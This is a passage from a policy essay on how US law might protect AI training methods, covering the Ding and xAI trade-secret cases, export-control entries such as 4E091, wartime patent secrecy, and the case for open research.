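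Employees may also take their general skill to a new job. In Villasenor's example, an engineer who has spent five years designing algorithms may use that experience to write new ones for a competitor, but may not take the old ones along. California, where many of the leading labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Under the 2016 Act, a judge may not keep people from taking a job merely because of what they know. Villasenor thinks this freedom helps explain American leadership in AI, since people often learn at a large company and then leave to start their own. It also lets some valuable know-how pass legally to a new employer whenever a senior researcher changes jobs.

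Villasenor considers the case where a company's AI system develops an algorithm that nobody at the company understands. He thinks the company can still own it as a trade secret. But to sue over it, the company would have to describe it in enough detail for the court and the defendant to know what was taken.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case over AI trade secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes thousands of pages on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The software is close to the cluster engineering on China's draft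 control list, but the chip blueprints among the files fall outside the usual meaning of algorithmic knowledge.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025. He argued that he could not have committed economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the statute did not require sponsorship (Courthouse News). At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers said that the documents were not trade secrets and that prosecutors wanted to turn Google's staff rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

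In August, Judge Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He saw no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood because they did not require a link to a foreign government.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

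Google detected and reported the copying, which supports the idea that companies can police their own secrets. But the risk of a year in prison might not deter someone who hopes to build a valuable company on stolen methods. The government seems to have wanted a stronger response. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies, including Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it. The department said Ding had claimed that Zhisuan could reproduce Google's infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

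### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She found no facts in the complaint suggesting that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026).

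The second version focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. In June Lin dismissed it for good, reasoning that a company does not encourage theft by asking a new hire to talk about past work (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential (The Next Web, 2026).

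Lin's ruling did not clear Li. xAI had sued him separately, and the FBI was investigating him. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, explained that if he answered xAI's questions, prosecutors might use his answers, but if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to hold his silence against him. An engineer may therefore face far more legal danger than the company that benefits from the engineer's knowledge.

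### Enforcement against Chinese companies

A California court could easily reach both Ding and OpenAI. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had more difficulty with Xtal, a Silicon Valley start-up founded by one of its former engineers. Jensen recounts that people linked to Xtal stole more than two million lines of code and that ASML won over $800 million in court. China nonetheless officially recognized a related company there, DJEL, as a promising "little giant". Mohr adds that Chinese courts have no equivalent of American discovery, so a foreign company may be unable to get the documents that would prove a theft.

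American prosecutors have struggled with Chinese state-owned firms too. A federal judge acquitted the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage after a trial without a jury, the Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the Pangang Group after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Neither case was about AI, but both suggest that the threat of prosecution may do little to deter Chinese state companies.

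### The three bodies of law compared

The table compares trade secret law with export control and with classification of the nuclear kind, which a secrecy statute for AI would copy.

| | Trade secret law | Export control | Nuclear-style classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to protect | The company, though a court may later disagree | BIS | Congress defines the category and officials apply it |
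| Whom it binds | Thieves, people who owe confidentiality and those who knowingly receive stolen secrets | Anyone who sends the technique abroad or releases it to certain foreign nationals | Everyone in the country, including the inventor |
| Independent discovery | The discoverer is free to use and share it | The discoverer also needs a licence to export it | The discovery is secret too |
| Effect of publication | Secrecy ends, though the owner can sue whoever leaked it | Published technology falls outside the EAR | The information stays secret until the government releases it |
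| Maximum prison term | 10 years for theft, 15 for economic espionage | 20 years for a wilful violation | Life, if the person meant to harm the United States |
| Burden on employers | Reasonable precautions that they choose themselves | Checking techniques and staff nationality against the rules, and applying for licences | Clearances, secure premises and strict limits on who knows what |
| Foreign staff | Same rules as for citizens | May need a licence, unless they are permanent residents | Normally excluded |

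To see how the laws would work, suppose the lab's secret data order lets it train models with 30% less compute. The lab explains the method to Priya, an engineer from India on a work visa. A year later she takes a job in Beijing and describes the method to her new colleagues from memory. Six months after that, a team in London discovers the same method and publishes it.

Under trade secret law, the lab can teach Priya the method once she has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the lab finds out that she broke the agreement in Beijing, it can sue her. Her lawyers will probably say that she used only her general skill, which is harder to disprove when she took no files. In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to show that part of the crime happened in the United States, because Priya is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. They might show, for example, that she sent notes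 to Beijing before she left. Once the London paper appears, anyone may use the method, but the lab could still claim damages for the Beijing company's six-month head start.

Suppose BIS has added the method to its export control list and requires a licence for China but not for India. The lab can teach it to Priya without a licence, because the deemed export rule depends on her citizenship, which is Indian. She would need a licence to pass it on in Beijing, and the lab would need one to sell it there. Officials would not have to prove that the lab had taken reasonable care to keep the method secret, but they would still have to learn of a conversation in Beijing and get hold of Priya. Once the London team publishes the method, American companies can share it with China too.

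Under a nuclear-style classification statute, Priya would probably never have learned the method, since she could not normally get a clearance. That would prevent this leak, whereas the other two laws mostly punish it afterwards. But the lab would have to do without her help on the project, and an American colleague with a clearance could still leak the method. Once the London paper came out, American researchers could not discuss the method without permission, while their British competitors used it openly.

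### When a leak costs the country more than the company

Critics reply that a company has too little reason to keep its secrets, because it bears only part of the cost of losing them. Suppose a leak would cost a lab $200 million, and better security would cut the annual chance of a leak from 10% to 5%. That security is worth $10 million a year to the lab. If the leak would also cost the rest of the country $2 billion, by helping a rival's armed forces or weakening other American companies, the security is worth $110 million a year to the country as a whole, but the lab has no commercial reason to spend more than $10 million on it.

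Security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a lab trying to keep out the most capable spies would have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, and might need help from the government. A lab in a close race with American competitors may reasonably decide that speed matters more.

People who prefer trade secret law have a good answer to this part of the objection, which is that the government can pay for the extra security without deciding who may share an idea. Jensen proposes tax credits for cyber defence and wants AI companies to count as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help. In July 2026, former officials also told the House Intelligence Committee that intelligence agencies should put more resources into protecting AI companies from espionage (Defense One, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage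 convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Subsidies would not help the government find out what the labs have discovered. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner argued that national security requires the government both to protect leading companies' secrets and to monitor what they are building, and she thought it could do both. Villasenor would strictly limit what companies must disclose, because hackers might steal the information from the government. If he is right, officials may have to choose between learning about a dangerous method early and keeping it secret.

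Trade secret law does not stop owners from sharing their own secrets. A lab may publish its best method to attract researchers, or license it to a company in Shanghai, and neither is theft. People who mainly fear Chinese espionage can accept this limit if they trust American companies not to sell their most valuable methods to China. The limit is a much bigger problem for people who fear misuse.

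## The case for keeping AI research open

Trade secret law lets a lab choose whether to publish its best method or keep it secret. Defenders of open research want labs to keep that choice and hope they will often publish. They think the United States got ahead in AI because researchers shared ideas quickly and American employers could hire talented people from anywhere. They expect controls on ideas to damage both advantages, though many of them accept controls on physical goods, such as chips or chipmaking machines.

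### How open exchange built the field

OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a design Google had published. An export rule would have let Google share the design privately with another American company, but Google had little reason to help a competitor. Publication made the design available to everyone, including people Google would never have thought to tell.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown's CSET, Flynn (2020) explains why companies gave away even software they had paid to write. Outside programmers improve it for free, new employees already know how to use it, and the company can sell related products. Flynn compares the free software libraries behind AI systems to a machine shop where anyone can make specialised tools. American developers share this software mainly over the internet, so an export control would also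 make it harder for them to share it with one another.

Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's work. In 2025, the developers of 80 out of 95 notable AI models did not release their training code, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. The report warns that this makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results and test safety claims. A legal control would require the secrecy that developers now choose for commercial reasons.

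American researchers also have more to learn from abroad than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that China now leads in AI publications and citations. Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. If both countries restricted publication, American labs would lose more than they would have a decade ago.

Rivals also benefit from openness. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) credit it with bringing in start-ups and independent researchers, but they also think it lets adversaries skip years of work and save billions of dollars, with DeepSeek's R1 as an example. People who fear misuse also object that a published method reaches terrorists and reckless developers along with everyone else.

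Industry support for openness is weaker than it looks. In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them. Mozilla wrote in Tech Policy Press that it signed because it sees openness as a possible route to safety. But the letter was about sharing weights rather than algorithms, and OpenAI does not publish the training code for its leading models.

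### Controlling equipment and chips instead

Flynn wanted the government to control the equipment for making AI chips but not general-purpose algorithms. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 94% of the world market for this equipment. A single firm made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and sold a few dozen a year at about $116 million each. Officials can count and track such machines, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Flynn also thought companies would do little to help enforce controls on software they wanted as many people as possible to use.

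Flynn advised against broad controls on chips before chipmaking equipment was under tighter control, because China might respond by making its own chips. After American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors, and it became the fastest in the world. The United States has since gone further than Flynn advised, restricting both equipment and chips.

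The latest step is a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using remote access to get round limits on shipping chips.

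Chip controls also make a leaked training method less useful. But they do little about methods that improve a finished model with little compute, and better training methods still let a lab do more with the chips it has. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) is more favourable. It credits the controls with a commanding American lead in some areas but doubts that the effect will last.

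Some defenders of openness also reject chip controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call these controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them more firmly at home. They wrote just after the June order against Anthropic, which they think showed foreign governments and businesses that depending on American AI is a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and marketed it with a promise of borderless access. A Japanese lab, Sakana, advertised its model as free from export-control risk.

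Z.ai could certainly change its advertising in a day, though it can't have built GLM-5.2 that quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) drew the same lesson in *Sovereign by necessity*, from the University of Surrey in Britain, which advises small and middle powers to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. These responses are good evidence about the drawbacks of cutting off a service that foreigners already use. They are weaker evidence about a control on unpublished training methods, which foreign customers never had.

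### Who would bear the cost

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would deny most of the labs' engineers access to their own best models.

That conclusion goes too far, because the deemed export rule does not cover the many foreign-born engineers who have become American citizens or permanent residents. The share who would need a licence is therefore smaller than 70%, perhaps much smaller, and would depend on which countries a control covered. Even so, a lab could lose people it can't easily replace. Flynn points out that many American-born researchers choose an employer partly for the chance to work with the best people from other countries,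 so a rule that drove foreigners away could drive away some Americans too.

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose a compromise in which labs would vet staff according to the risk each person poses instead of excluding foreigners. Labs could then keep recruiting abroad while more closely monitoring the people with access to their most valuable methods.

Flynn also expected export controls to hurt small businesses and start-ups more than large companies, because much of the compliance work costs about the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose a lab with 3,000 employees and a start-up with 12 both use a listed technique. Each has to work out what the entry covers, check its staff's nationalities, restrict access to the code and perhaps apply for licences. The large lab probably has lawyers who already do this. At the start-up, the job may fall to a founder, and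 one engineer waiting for a licence would be a twelfth of the staff.

University research groups have the same problem. A professor with six doctoral students, three of them from China, can't easily move half the group to another project. Research meant for publication is normally exempt from the EAR, so the burden would depend on how much work fell outside the exemption. Flynn doesn't estimate the cost to start-ups or universities. Controlling only a short list of advanced training methods might directly affect few universities, since companies developed 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and a university developed only one.

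Controls on algorithmic knowledge might even benefit large companies. If the law kept smaller rivals from learning the best methods, labs that already had them would face less competition. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

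The best evidence on compulsory secrecy comes from the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep the contents of a patent application secret. It issued more than 11,000 such orders, affecting about one in 25 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at the end of November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure the harm secrecy had done.

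Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war. All the companies in his main sample had held patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order, but some had a much larger share of their inventions made secret than others. Companies with a larger share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was found mainly among companies with fewer than 20 earlier patents and those without a government research contract. Some of them may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts that this explains the result, because large companies would have found that switch easier and they reacted less.

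Whether secrecy held back other inventors was harder to measure, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Other inventors cited those patents more than ordinary ones once they became public, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look helpful. Gross instead used differences in how long patents stayed secret, which could be five years for an invention filed in 1940 but was only months for one filed in 1945. He compared secret patents from each year with others of the same type and age.

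Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap was largest in citations from inventions that came three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work, since other inventors eventually returned to the ideas. He found no such loss for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with other suppliers.

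Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Gross's study also offers some support for secrecy, because the orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders ended. This evidence can't show whether foreign spies had learned about the inventions.

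A secrecy order was much harsher than an export licence because it also stopped an inventor from sharing or selling the invention at home, so the wartime results are a better guide to a secrecy statute for AI than to export controls. Even under such a statute, a large lab that could use a secret method in its own products would lose less than the small companies Gross studied. Gross notes that companies that already rely on secrecy may benefit when the government imposes it on their rivals.

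The wartime secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, that delay spans nearly four halvings. Losing a generation of follow-on work would therefore do more harm in AI than in synthetic rubber. The experience of the wartime contractors suggests that letting approved researchers share secret methods with one another is one way to limit the damage.

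The government has also considered using secrecy for commercial advantage. In 2012, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning the ability of American companies to profit fully from their own research. Companies and lobby groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information, prevent sales and push research out of the patent system. Officials had raised similar worries in August 1945, when they discussed keeping secrecy orders in peacetime.

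### The China Initiative and the movement of researchers

A control can also deter people from activities it doesn't forbid. In November 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors brought several cases against university scientists, often for failing to disclose ties to China rather than for theft. Some of these cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022.

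A licence rule would single out foreign staff by nationality, and a researcher who broke it could face prosecution, though applying for a licence is much less frightening than a criminal investigation. Besides affecting the people whom officials refused, the rule might lead some researchers who could have got a licence to work on something else or in another country.

The United States is less able to absorb such losses than it used to be. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. These figures imply that the number in 2024 was still more than half its 2017 level. The country still gains more of these people than it loses, but its net gain, as a 12-month average, fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

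Export controls on AI techniques can't have caused this decline, because the United States had no general controls of that kind. Immigration policy and the job market are more likely causes. Canada and Germany both lost more AI researchers than they gained in 2025, so researchers were not simply choosing other rich countries. The data leave out talent in China, so they do not show how many researchers moved between China and the United States, which is the most important gap for a debate about Chinese access to American methods.

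The numbers are small compared with the roughly 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, according to the same survey. But a few exceptional people can matter a great deal in AI, and because the net inflow is close to zero, a modest deterrent could turn it into a net loss.

### How much the leading labs still publish

Supporters of controls can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the leading labs already keep their best methods secret, so controlling only those methods would take little away from open science.

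In 2020, according to Stanford, developers released the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for. By 2025, they released it as open source for only four out of 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models.

The release of training code is an imperfect measure of openness. A lab can explain an idea in a paper without releasing its code, as Google did with many of its discoveries, and it can release code that omits the most valuable tricks. The figures also count models rather than papers, so they don't measure what share of the labs' discoveries reaches the public. They do show that outsiders can now rebuild very few leading models from what the developers release.

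This weakens Flynn's argument, which dates from a time when companies shared most of their general-purpose methods. Flynn thought controls on such methods would fail partly because their owners wanted them to spread. He was much more willing to control specialised software that companies sold for profit, since they already had a reason to protect it. An unpublished training method is now closer to that software, because a lab that hides a method from its American competitors also has a strong reason to help keep it from Chinese ones.

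Defenders of openness can answer that important research still happens in public. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes its methods and code. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B model is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which is a kind of algorithmic knowledge. If officials put the best data-cleaning methods on a control list, they would have to decide what to do when a nonprofit independently found one and wanted to publish it.

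Controlling only secret methods would avoid most of the harm to publishing and university research, but it would still make it harder for AI labs to hire and keep foreign staff. A deemed export rule would affect, for example, an engineer from China who works on an unpublished method at a San Francisco lab.

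## Can a rule say which AI techniques are controlled?

Whether that engineer needs a licence depends first on whether officials can describe the method in terms a lab can apply. This is the first point on which the five positions differ. Advocates of export licences need an entry for each technique they want to restrict, and supporters of a secrecy statute need a category that Congress can write into law. Trade secret law needs no list, because the owner identifies the secret when it sues. Treasury's proposed investment ban avoids the problem by covering nearly every Chinese AI company. Defenders of open research doubt that anyone can write a definition that covers the important methods but not ordinary science.

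### How a control list entry works

Each entry on the US control list has a five-character code. In 4E091, for example, 4 stands for computers, E stands for technology, and 091 identifies the particular entry. Other letters include A for equipment and D for software. Each entry gives the reasons for control, the destinations for which exporters need a licence, any exceptions, and the features that determine whether it covers an item.

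Entries work best when engineers can measure those features. *The Commerce Control List*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, includes an entry for quantum computers, 4A906. It covers a machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, only if it makes at most one error in every 10,000 standard operations. For a machine with 500 to 699 qubits, the limit is four errors in every 1,000 operations. At 2,000 qubits, the error rate no longer matters. A manufacturer can therefore test its machine to find out whether it needs a licence.

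The list usually covers know-how by tying it to a listed product. Entry 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing or producing listed computers and software. A general note to the list limits such entries to technology "required" for the listed item, and the EAR defines "required" technology as the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. A company that built a computer fast enough to be listed would therefore need a licence to show a foreign customer the design that gets it past the listed speed. It would not need one to share the instructions for assembling the case, even though every such computer has a case, because the case isn't what makes the computer fast.

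AI training methods fit this structure badly because BIS would have to attach them to an entry for AI models, and the list has none. If BIS listed models above a certain level of ability, it would still have to decide which methods were peculiarly responsible for that ability. Leading models combine many techniques, most of which work just as well in harmless models.

One paragraph of 4E001 takes another approach by covering technology for developing "intrusion software" (programs built to get past a computer's defences), whether or not the program itself is on the control list. Defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a note exempts vulnerability reporting and cyber incident response.

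### The 2018 review

In Section 1758 of ECRA, Congress told the administration to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and authorised Commerce to control their export. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists the three things officials must consider before choosing a technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. Once they have chosen one, Commerce must at least require a licence to export it to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

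BIS published that notice on 19 November 2018 to ask the public for help. It named 14 broad fields, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under artificial intelligence it gave 11 examples:

- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
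- planning, such as scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chips

The examples include methods such as reinforcement learning, tasks such as machine translation, and hardware such as chips. Together they covered most of what a university course on AI teaches. BIS planned to search the 14 fields for specific technologies worth controlling, and did not offer the examples as draft entries. It asked how to define an emerging technology, how mature one should be before the government controls it, and how controls would affect American leadership. It also promised not to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research, which the EAR does not cover.

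BIS first gave the public 30 days to comment, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 after people asked for more time. Companies, trade groups and universities mostly objected that the fields were far too broad, that foreign developers already had much of the technology, and that the United States should act only with its allies.

Flynn's 2020 paper for CSET started from BIS's notice and opposed controls on general-purpose algorithms. Flynn thought that software and trained algorithms for very specific applications were useful targets for control, but that existing rules already covered them. By that reasoning, there is little case for adding training methods to the control list, because they are about as general as algorithms can be.

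The notice led to very little on AI. BIS later wrote the detailed entry for quantum computers, another technology in the notice, and from 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips. Both have features that an engineer can measure. BIS never wrote a general entry for any of the AI methods. Siwen Cremean, a law student at Berkeley and former Marine Corps officer, argues in *AI Export Controls: Safeguard or a Straitjacket?* (Cremean, 2025) that agencies held back because many controls on AI software would not work.

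### The control on satellite-image software

BIS did write one narrow control on AI software, which took effect on 6 January 2020. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a design that scans images for patterns. The network had to automate the analysis of "geospatial imagery and point clouds". Geospatial images show the earth's surface, usually from a satellite or aircraft, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions in space. The software also had to do all of the following:

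1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and so collecting positive and negative examples of an object of interest.
2. Adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, to reduce the variation between pixels.
3. Train the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to identify objects in images by matching their rotational patterns with those of the positive examples.

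Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS judged applications case by case. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) noted that the control did not appear to come directly from the emerging-technology review. BIS later described the control as consistent with section 1758.

The precise wording made the control easy to avoid. It covered only software that met all four conditions, so a developer could have avoided it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands, or by using a transformer instead of a convolutional network. By the end of 2020, Google researchers had shown that transformers could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images.

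The lawyers Braverman and Wong (2020) pointed out in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the control reached beyond spy satellites to some software for self-driving cars, which use point clouds to sense the road. Yet it did not restrict know-how. BIS's table of temporary entries lists the software under 0D521, but the row for technology, 0E521, is empty. A company could therefore explain its approach to a foreign engineer without a licence under this control, as long as it did not share the software or source code.

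BIS had put the software in 0Y521, the holding category that Mayer Brown has suggested for AI models. An item stays there for one year. BIS may extend that twice, by a year each time, if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common control lists. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal.

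BIS used both extensions, which took the control to 6 January 2023. The head of BIS could have extended it further only by publishing a decision that this served the national interest. BIS's table still shows the 2023 date, and a copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, records no amendment after January 2022. The control therefore seems to have lapsed after three years. Software of this kind would then be EAR99, the label for items that the EAR covers but the control list does not name. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence.

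### The entry for model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used a numerical threshold, instead of a description, to define which models were controlled. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented new controls on chips and on the weights of certain closed models, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry on weights, 4E091, covered AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and required a licence to export their weights to any destination, with some exceptions.

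Notes to the entry explain how to count the operations. For each item of training data, a simple network with N weights needs about 2N operations to produce an answer and another 4N to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens (fragments of words).

The drafters expected developers to try to avoid the count. A company could train a huge model, have it generate a large amount of text, and then train a second model on that text using relatively few operations. If more than 10% of the second model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the company had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the first model's weights were also unpublished, it had to add the operations used to train that model.

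The drafters exempted published weights. They also exempted models built on published ones, unless the extra training was very large. A closed model was exempt if it had used less compute than a developer would need to match the most capable open model with the best published methods. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says this would have let the threshold "float upwards" as open models improved. The firm warned that companies might find it difficult to work out whether a model qualified. Companies could ask BIS instead.

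Better training methods would have lowered that last figure again, since a developer who knows them needs less compute to match the same open model. The drafters anticipated this and, to give companies certainty, ruled that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". But the 10²⁶ threshold did not fall with better methods either, so algorithmic progress would have steadily weakened the control, as it weakens the compute thresholds in Treasury's investment rule.

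None of this restricted methods. Entry 4E091 was classified as computer technology, but its text covered only weights. Entry 4E001 did not cover the methods either, because it applies to know-how for listed equipment and software, and BIS had classed the weights as neither. A lab could have emailed the complete recipe for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to a company in Shanghai without a licence under either entry, but would have needed one to send the weights themselves to a company in India.

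The entry never had practical effect. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days earlier, Commerce issued a press release saying it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and export risks. In November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

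The text of 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models by letter instead. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and noted that the government had never enforced it.

### One technique, three draft entries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good technique on which to test the drafting methods, because its later history is known. Suppose a lab had developed it in secret, as in the case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine, and BIS wanted to list it at the start of 2022. BIS could write the entry in three ways:

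- By name: technology for training a language model in which people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to score highly.
- By performance gain: technology that lets a developer reach a given score on listed tests with no more than half the compute that the best published method needs.
- By end use: technology for training a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

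A lab could apply the entry by name fairly easily, since its engineers know whether they are following those steps. But the entry would apply equally to a hospital that tunes a small model to write clearer discharge letters and a company building the most capable model in the world. It would also miss close substitutes. In December 2022 Anthropic published a variant in which a model, rather than people, makes many of the comparisons. The following spring, researchers at Stanford published a method that learns directly from people's choices, with no second model and no reinforcement learning. The entry would have had a gap in its coverage within a year and a much larger one within 18 months. BIS could add "or similar methods", but then labs would no longer know what the entry covered.

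The entry defined by performance gain would not have these holes, because the steps of the method would not matter. But whether it covered the technique at all would depend on which tests BIS picked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of an earlier model with 175 billion. That is an enormous gain if the listed test measures human preference, but the same training slightly lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests.

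It would also cover things BIS did not want to control, such as a better way of removing duplicate web pages from training data, or a student's discovery of a costly mistake in popular training software. It would miss progress made in small steps. Ten techniques that each cut compute by 7% would together cut it by more than half, but none of the ten would need a licence. Labs would have to run expensive comparisons to learn whether the law applied, and a saving measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

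The baseline would determine how quickly this entry went out of date. If BIS fixed it at the start of 2022, ordinary progress would halve the compute needed within about eight months, on Epoch AI's central estimate. By the autumn, any lab that had kept up with the field would need a licence. If the baseline moved with published research, the entry would stay current, but a lab that needed a licence in March might not need one in June because a competitor had published a paper in between.

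The entry defined by end use would last longest, because software will still have vulnerabilities after labs have replaced all of today's training methods. The paragraph on intrusion software already works in much the same way. But the entry would wrongly cover companies that train models to find flaws in order to fix them, so BIS would need an exemption like the existing one for defenders.

But the entry would miss a great deal. An engineer could teach the technique to a foreign company that makes customer service chatbots, and the company could later use it to train a model for hacking. Lawyers could also argue that the technique is not "peculiarly responsible" for a model's hacking skill, since it improves almost everything a chatbot does. If they were right, the entry would not cover the technique BIS wrote it to control. Drafting by end use is therefore more promising for people who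 fear a particular misuse than for those who want to keep a general lead over China.

### Narrow entries, short lives and private letters

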